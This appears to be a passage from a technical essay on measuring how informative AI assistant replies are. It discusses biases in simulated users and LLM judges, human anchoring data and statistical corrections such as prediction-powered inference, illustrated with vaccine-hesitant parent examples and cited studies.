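The target is the panel's average, not a human verdict. Zhu and colleagues state that a bias shared by all the judges becomes part of that average, and judges' mistakes overlap enough that a panel amounts to far fewer independent votes than it has members. Rotation reduces the effect of self-preference but doesn't remove it. On MindEval, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave its own sessions 4.84 out of 5, while the other four judges gave them 4.33 on average. Because Claude takes every fifth turn, its scores raise its own average by about 0.1.

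Zhu and colleagues rotated only the judges, but an evaluator of informativeness could rotate the simulators as well. With three model families, the evaluator could pair simulator A with judge B, simulator B with judge C, and simulator C with judge A. No reply would then receive a same-family bonus. To measure that bonus, the evaluator would also have to include some same-family pairings.

### Errors that every family shares

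A crossed design detects a difference between related and unrelated models, so it can't detect a mistake that all of them make. Suppose every simulator and judge wrongly assumes that the worried parent already knows about the retraction. The reply explaining it then gets a low score in all nine pairings of three families. In the additive model, the error lowers m for that reply, while d is zero.

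Sometimes the shared error comes from the method used to build the simulators. Tennenholtz and colleagues examine a common practice in which a model labels how a complete conversation went and developers train a simulator to reproduce the user's side from that label. The label then partly reflects what the original assistant did. Suppose a shopping assistant recommended two products equally often, and users bought one 80% of the time and the other 20%. Half the recorded conversations end in a purchase, so the simulator buys half the time. A new assistant that always recommends the better product should succeed 80% of the time, but in simulation it still scores 50%.

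A simulated learner would have the same flaw if its card were based on what a real user understood by the end of a recorded conversation. A good new assistant would get too little credit, because the card would already fix how much the user learns. Tennenholtz and colleagues recommend using only traits the user had before the conversation, or updating the user's state at each turn from what has happened so far.

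Tennenholtz and colleagues repeated their work with another model family. Real users in their chatbot data took 4.3 turns per conversation on average. Simulators trained on labels for whole conversations took 7.4 turns when built with Gemini and 6.9 when built with Qwen3. An evaluator who compared only the two simulators would have found close agreement. The team could see that both took too many turns because they also had the human conversations.

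## How much human data does it take to anchor the scores?

A human anchor is data from real people that sets or corrects a score made by models. An evaluator can collect it from people before they read a reply, from people after they read it, or from people who grade the same replies as the judge, and each choice removes different errors.

| What people supply | Error it removes | Error it leaves |
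|---|---|---|
| Beliefs before reading | A wrong prior | Wrong updating by the simulator, and the judge's mistakes |
| Beliefs or test answers, before and after reading | A wrong prior, wrong updating and, with a fixed key, the judge's mistakes | Noise in people's answers, and the effect of being tested |
| Grades for the replies | The judge's misreading of the reply or the card | A false belief on the card |

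Priors require the least data collection because they don't depend on the reply. One survey of hesitant parents can supply the priors for every reply about the MMR vaccine, including replies from new assistants. In the earlier example, replacing the simulated belief in the retraction (0.80) with the real one (0.30) raises that reply's score from 0.20 bits to 0.75. The calculation still assumes that parents update by Bayes' rule, and testing that requires data collected after they read the reply.

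Collecting only human posteriors can make the score worse. Real parents who read that reply end at 0.79, so measuring from the simulated prior of 0.80 gives a belief shift of almost zero.

The kind of human data also determines what the corrected score measures. Correcting a judge with satisfaction ratings gives a better estimate of satisfaction, but in KnowSim's experiments people who gave higher ratings tended to learn less.

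### Asking people before and after a reply

The most direct way to find out what people believe is to ask them. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) had 304 American adults judge 24 statements each, half of them factual claims and half opinions. Participants rated each statement on a slider from 0 (certainly false, or complete disagreement) to 100 (certainly true, or complete agreement), read an AI response, and then rated the statement again. On factual claims the AI was always right, but participants weren't told this. On opinions it took the participant's side half the time.

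| | Factual claims | Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Participants on the AI's side before reading | 63.3% | 50.0% |
| Participants on the AI's side after reading | 80.0% | 65.2% |
| Average movement towards the AI's position | 15.4 points | 10.9 points |

A fifth of the judgments about facts were therefore still wrong just after people had read the correct answer. Across both tasks, 22.1% of beliefs did not move at all and 19.3% moved away from the AI's position. Some of the movement away came from misreading, since people misidentified the AI's position in 9.8% of cases. When Wu and colleagues measured movement relative to the position people thought the AI had taken, the share moving away fell to 12.2%. A simulator that interprets every reply correctly would probably produce few such movements.

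The experiment also varied the tone of the replies while keeping their content the same. Neutral wording moved beliefs by 15.6 points on average, assertive wording by 13.2 and hedged wording by 10.6. A judge that rates only what is new in a reply would give all three versions the same score.

Collecting about 7,300 pairs of beliefs for the experiment cost at most $2,304 in participant payments, before any platform fees, or roughly 30 cents a pair. Pairs from one person are not independent, and a specialised audience such as vaccine-hesitant parents would cost more to recruit. Still, most organisations that evaluate assistants could afford a sample of this size.

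The design has weaknesses that an evaluator could avoid. The second slider showed people their first answer, which may have kept their second answer close to it. The slider could not be set to 50, so nobody could express complete uncertainty. Wu and colleagues excluded ten people who got fewer than half the factual claims right, which may have removed some of the readers whom the AI helped least. Every statement came with a response, so the experiment doesn't show how much people's answers drift when they have read nothing relevant.

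Slider positions are also hard to convert into bits, because the divergence is infinite for anyone who moves away from exactly 0 or 100. The evaluator has to replace these extremes with less certain values. For a person who goes from 0 to 80, treating the 0 as 1% gives 4.6 bits, while treating it as 0.1% gives 7.3, and a few such people can dominate an average.

### Beliefs from a betting market

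*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) measures beliefs using prices from Polymarket, a platform where people bet on future events, so it doesn't need to survey anyone. If a contract that pays one dollar when an event happens trades at 30 cents, traders collectively put the event's probability at roughly 30%. The benchmark gives a model a forecasting question, and the model proposes a smaller question whose answer should change beliefs about the larger one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 later determines whether and when events answered the smaller question. The score is the shift in belief, measured in bits, from the average price in the 24 hours before that moment to the average in the 24 hours after.

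Eight models each wrote one smaller question for each of 293 forecasting questions. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.016 bits. A randomly chosen moment scored 0.007 bits because prices are always moving, so nearly half of the best score is background movement. Only three models beat this baseline by a statistically significant margin. The random moment is a control, like an irrelevant passage in a test of a simulator.

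Market prices reflect real beliefs, but they are the beliefs of bettors, and people who stake more money have more influence on the price. The bettors never read the model's question, and other news can move the price on the same day. CruxBench also scores questions, while an informativeness score rates replies. CruxBench scores can depend heavily on timing. When the forecasting question was whether anyone would return the jewels stolen from the Louvre, one model asked whether police would identify or arrest a suspect, and another asked whether a suspect would be both arrested and charged. The arrests came four days before the charges, so the first question scored 0.135 bits and the second 0.002.

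Market prices could therefore anchor a score for what would be news to well-informed traders. They don't measure what would be news to a worried parent, and no market exists for most of what people ask assistants. They help with the problem of circularity because people with money at stake determine how much the news mattered, and a model identifies only when it arrived.

### Correcting 2,000 scores with 100 people

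An evaluator who can afford some human data, but not for every reply, can use it to correct the model's average. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a general method for this that makes no assumptions about how the model produces its scores. For an average, it works as follows (the numbers are invented):

1. The model scores 2,000 replies, with an average of 0.60 bits.
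2. The evaluator draws another 100 replies at random from the same source. A real person reads each one and states a belief before and after, which gives a human score. The model scores these replies too.
3. The evaluator subtracts the model's score from the human score for each of the 100 replies. The average difference is −0.17 bits.
4. The corrected estimate is 0.60 − 0.17 = 0.43 bits.

The uncertainty has one part from each sample. If the model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.25 and the differences have one of 0.30, then

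variance = 0.25² / 2,000 + 0.30² / 100 ≈ 0.00093.

This gives a 95% interval of 0.37 to 0.49. The model's scores alone would give a much narrower interval, 0.59 to 0.61, but it would be too high. If human scores have a standard deviation of 0.40, an evaluator using only human scores would need about 172 people (0.40² / 0.00093) to match the precision that 100 people give when combined with the model's scores.

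Scoring more replies with the model would hardly help, because almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 100 differences between human and model scores. Even with unlimited model scores, the estimate from 100 people would be only as precise as one from about 178 people without the model.

The correlation ρ between human and model scores matters most, and in this example it is 0.66. With unlimited model scores, each person is worth at most 1 / (1 − ρ²) people. A correlation of 0.71 would double the value of the human data, and 0.95 would multiply it by ten. The correlation between KnowledgeGain's tuned simulator and its students' gains was only 0.26. With that correlation and the same standard deviations, the simple correction would make 100 people worth only 92, because the model would add more noise than it removed. The standard remedy is to multiply the model's scores by a weight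 in both samples. With the best weight, about 0.4 here, the 100 people are worth 107.

Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, adapted the method to comparisons between two systems and tested it on six sets of machine translations with human scores. For GEMBA, a language-model judge, the uncorrected 95% intervals contained the true difference between systems only about 30% of the time. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than those from human scores alone. The share of human labels saved was roughly the squared correlation between the human and automatic score differences, so a judge that rates single replies well can still save few labels if it compares pairs of replies poorly.

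Comparing assistants takes many more people than estimating one average. The next table continues the invented example and shows how many people are needed per assistant for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. Each person reads one reply, and the model scores 2,000 replies per assistant.

| True difference between assistants | People only | People plus model scores |
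|---|---|---|
| 0.20 bits | 63 | 36 |
| 0.10 bits | 251 | 149 |
| 0.05 bits | 1,005 | 703 |

A hundred people per assistant can thus reveal a large error in a leaderboard but can't reliably show which of two similar assistants is better. Using the same questions for both assistants would usually reduce the number of people needed. In the translation data, using different inputs for the two systems raised the variance of the corrected estimates by an average of 11% to 167%, depending on the dataset. The smallest samples in the table also need caution, because Gao and colleagues found in simulations that the standard test can report too many false differences when there are few human scores. A permutation test, which repeatedly flips the signs of the differences at random, was more reliable.

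### A limit on what the judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved that a judge no more capable than the model it evaluates can't reduce the human labels needed by more than half, however many replies it scores. The theorem has four conditions:

- The true score of each reply is yes or no, such as correct or incorrect.
- The evaluator chooses the replies for human labelling at random.
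- The correction is unbiased, so it is right on average.
- The judge's verdict matches the true score at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model earns a "yes".

The last condition makes the most sense when the judge and the model answer the same questions. If the model gets 90% right and the judge would get 85%, the judge is weaker than the model, so the limit applies.

Informativeness scores meet the theorem's conditions only in some cases. A belief shift in bits isn't a yes-or-no score, so the theorem doesn't cover it, although the ceiling of 1 / (1 − ρ²) still applies to the correction described above. Whether a reader answers a test question correctly after reading is a yes-or-no score. In KnowledgeGain's second human study, readers got up to 88% of these answers right. At that rate, a simulator would have to predict more than 88% of individual answers correctly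 before it could save more than half the human labels. If only 60% of readers succeeded, the theorem wouldn't apply to a simulator that predicted 70% of answers correctly, but that simulator still might not save many labels.

General capability matters less here than in Dorner and colleagues' setting because the assistant and the simulator do different tasks. The assistant writes the reply, and the simulator predicts what a reader will learn from it. A newer assistant isn't necessarily better than an older simulator at predicting readers, and a highly capable simulator can still be poor at it.

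Dorner and colleagues also show why a high rate of agreement with people is weak evidence that a simulator or judge is reliable. A simulator that always predicted that the reader would answer correctly would match 88% of the readers in KnowledgeGain's study, but it would save no human labels because it would never distinguish one reader from another. A judge that agrees with people 85% of the time can still overstate or understate an assistant's score by up to 15 points, so two assistants would have to differ by more than 30 points before it was certain to rank them correctly.

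In the paper's experiments, the savings mostly stayed below the limit. With yes-or-no verdicts, the judges more than doubled the value of human labels only when the strongest models of the time graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. These models are old, but the theorem doesn't depend on which models are used. The limit loosens when the judge is better than the model it grades. If the judge makes half as many mistakes, each human label could be worth up to four labels used without a judge.

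### Judges whose error rates have bounds

Some evaluators need only a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a reply taught the reader anything. For this case, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, model the judge's two error rates directly. If θ is the true share of informative replies, then

share the judge calls informative = f + (t − f) · θ,

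where t is the share of informative replies that the judge recognises and f is the share of uninformative ones that it wrongly accepts. Suppose a judge calls 60% of replies informative, with t at 0.9 and f at 0.3. The true share is then (0.6 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.3), or 50%. If f were really 0.4, the true share would be 40%, so a small sample of human labels can leave the answer quite uncertain.

The method estimates θ, t and f together by finding the values that make all the human and judge labels most probable. To keep the estimate from drifting to implausible error rates, it confines t and f to ranges calculated from the human labels. These ranges are wide when there are few labels and narrow as more arrive. The estimate is somewhat biased whenever a true error rate lies outside its range. By default, Shen and colleagues use ranges that should contain each rate with 75% probability, so true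 rates will fall outside them fairly often.

In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with prediction-powered inference and similar methods, which is roughly the benefit of 10% more human labels. A version that groups replies by the judge's confidence and estimates each group's error rates separately reduced it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce, so the method is a useful refinement for small samples. But it doesn't reduce the number of people an evaluator needs by an order of magnitude, and it doesn't apply to scores in bits.

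Both approaches let human labels determine the size and direction of the correction. Correcting for a suspected bias without such labels is riskier. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) describes a correction for judges that favour long answers. On a set of machine-written summaries, the human scores also rose with length (a correlation of 0.79), and the correction made the judge worse at finding the best summaries. Removing a judge's preference for replies from its own model family could also make it less accurate if those replies really are better.

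### What a corrected average leaves wrong

The correction in the worked example subtracts 0.17 bits from the average score, but it doesn't show which replies the model overrated. Subtracting 0.17 bits from every reply's score would leave the ranking unchanged, so the correction is of almost no use to a developer who trains an assistant on individual scores.

A similar problem arises when users fall into different groups. Suppose half the readers are hesitant parents, for whom the model overstates the score by 0.40 bits, and the other half are parents who trust the vaccine, for whom it understates the score by 0.06 bits. The average difference is still −0.17 bits. Applying it to both groups leaves the hesitant parents' score 0.23 bits too high and the other parents' score 0.23 bits too low. An assistant that serves hesitant parents badly could then look like the better choice for them. The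 evaluator can fix this by drawing a separate random sample from each group, but reaching the same precision in every group can take about as many people per group as were first needed for the whole population.

A correction also applies only to the kind of replies that people scored. Data on vaccine replies don't show how far the model misjudges what people know about mortgages. Each new assistant needs its own correction, because the judge may overrate one assistant and underrate another. Even for the same assistant and topic, the correction can go out of date as public knowledge changes or as developers train the assistant to raise the judge's scores.

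The method also treats people's noisy answers as the truth. Someone who reports 50% and then 60% without learning anything adds 0.03 bits, so the human scores in the example and the corrected estimate would both be somewhat too high. Researchers could measure this excess by having some people read an irrelevant passage. Gao and colleagues leave disagreement between human raters out of their analysis, but it would matter more here, because two parents can truthfully report very different changes after the same reply.

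Answering questions before reading a reply can also change what people learn from it. A parent who has just answered a question about the retraction may read that part of the reply more carefully. To avoid this, an evaluator can randomly divide people into two groups, test one only after it reads the reply, and test the other without showing it the reply. The difference between the groups' averages is the average tested gain. This design can't produce a belief-shift score for each person, because nobody reports both a prior and a posterior.

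### What to show the judge

People's answers can also improve individual scores if the evaluator gives them to the judge as evidence. Many evaluators would try a stronger judge first. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) compared the effects of evidence and a stronger judge in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, a study of errors in generated text. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 whether source documents supported 1,100 claims, first without showing the documents and then with them. Balanced accuracy averages the share of unsupported claims the judge flags and the share of supported claims it accepts, so guessing scores 0.5.

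| Across the three judges | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 0.565 | 0.587 |
| Claim and source document | 0.775 | 0.795 |

The weakest judge with the document did far better than the strongest judge without it, even though the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. On a second dataset, Claude Opus 4.8 without the source passages also did worse than a cheaper judge that had them. In these comparisons, human labels rather than a model determined whether the judges were right. Other parts of the study are less secure. The researchers wrote down predictions before their runs, and only 32 of the 81 they tested met the thresholds they had set.

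A judge scoring informativeness lacks a record of what the user believes, which the parent's own answers could supply. This is an inference from Kumar and colleagues' result, since they did not test judges on users' beliefs.

The judge may not need much of that record. With only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the source, it found 98% as many errors as it did with the full text, but it also raised slightly more false alarms. A few statements from the parent about measles and vaccines may therefore be more useful than a long profile.

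A correct answer is a good substitute for the source only when the question has just one correct answer. On such questions, giving the judge the answer raised balanced accuracy to 0.919, compared with 0.852 for the supporting text. This favours using fixed answer keys to measure tested gain. On news summaries, adding a human-written summary to the article lowered balanced accuracy from 0.769 to 0.618, probably because the judge rejected true sentences that the human summary had left out. A card describing a typical hesitant parent could mislead a judge in the same way, since it describes only one of many sets of beliefs that such a parent might hold.

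Evidence about the wrong case did even more harm. With no source passages, the judge raised 12.4 false alarms per error-free answer. The right passages reduced this to 7.5, but passages of similar length from a different question increased it to 20.9. If judges treat users' beliefs as they treat documents, a detailed card describing someone else could be worse than no card.
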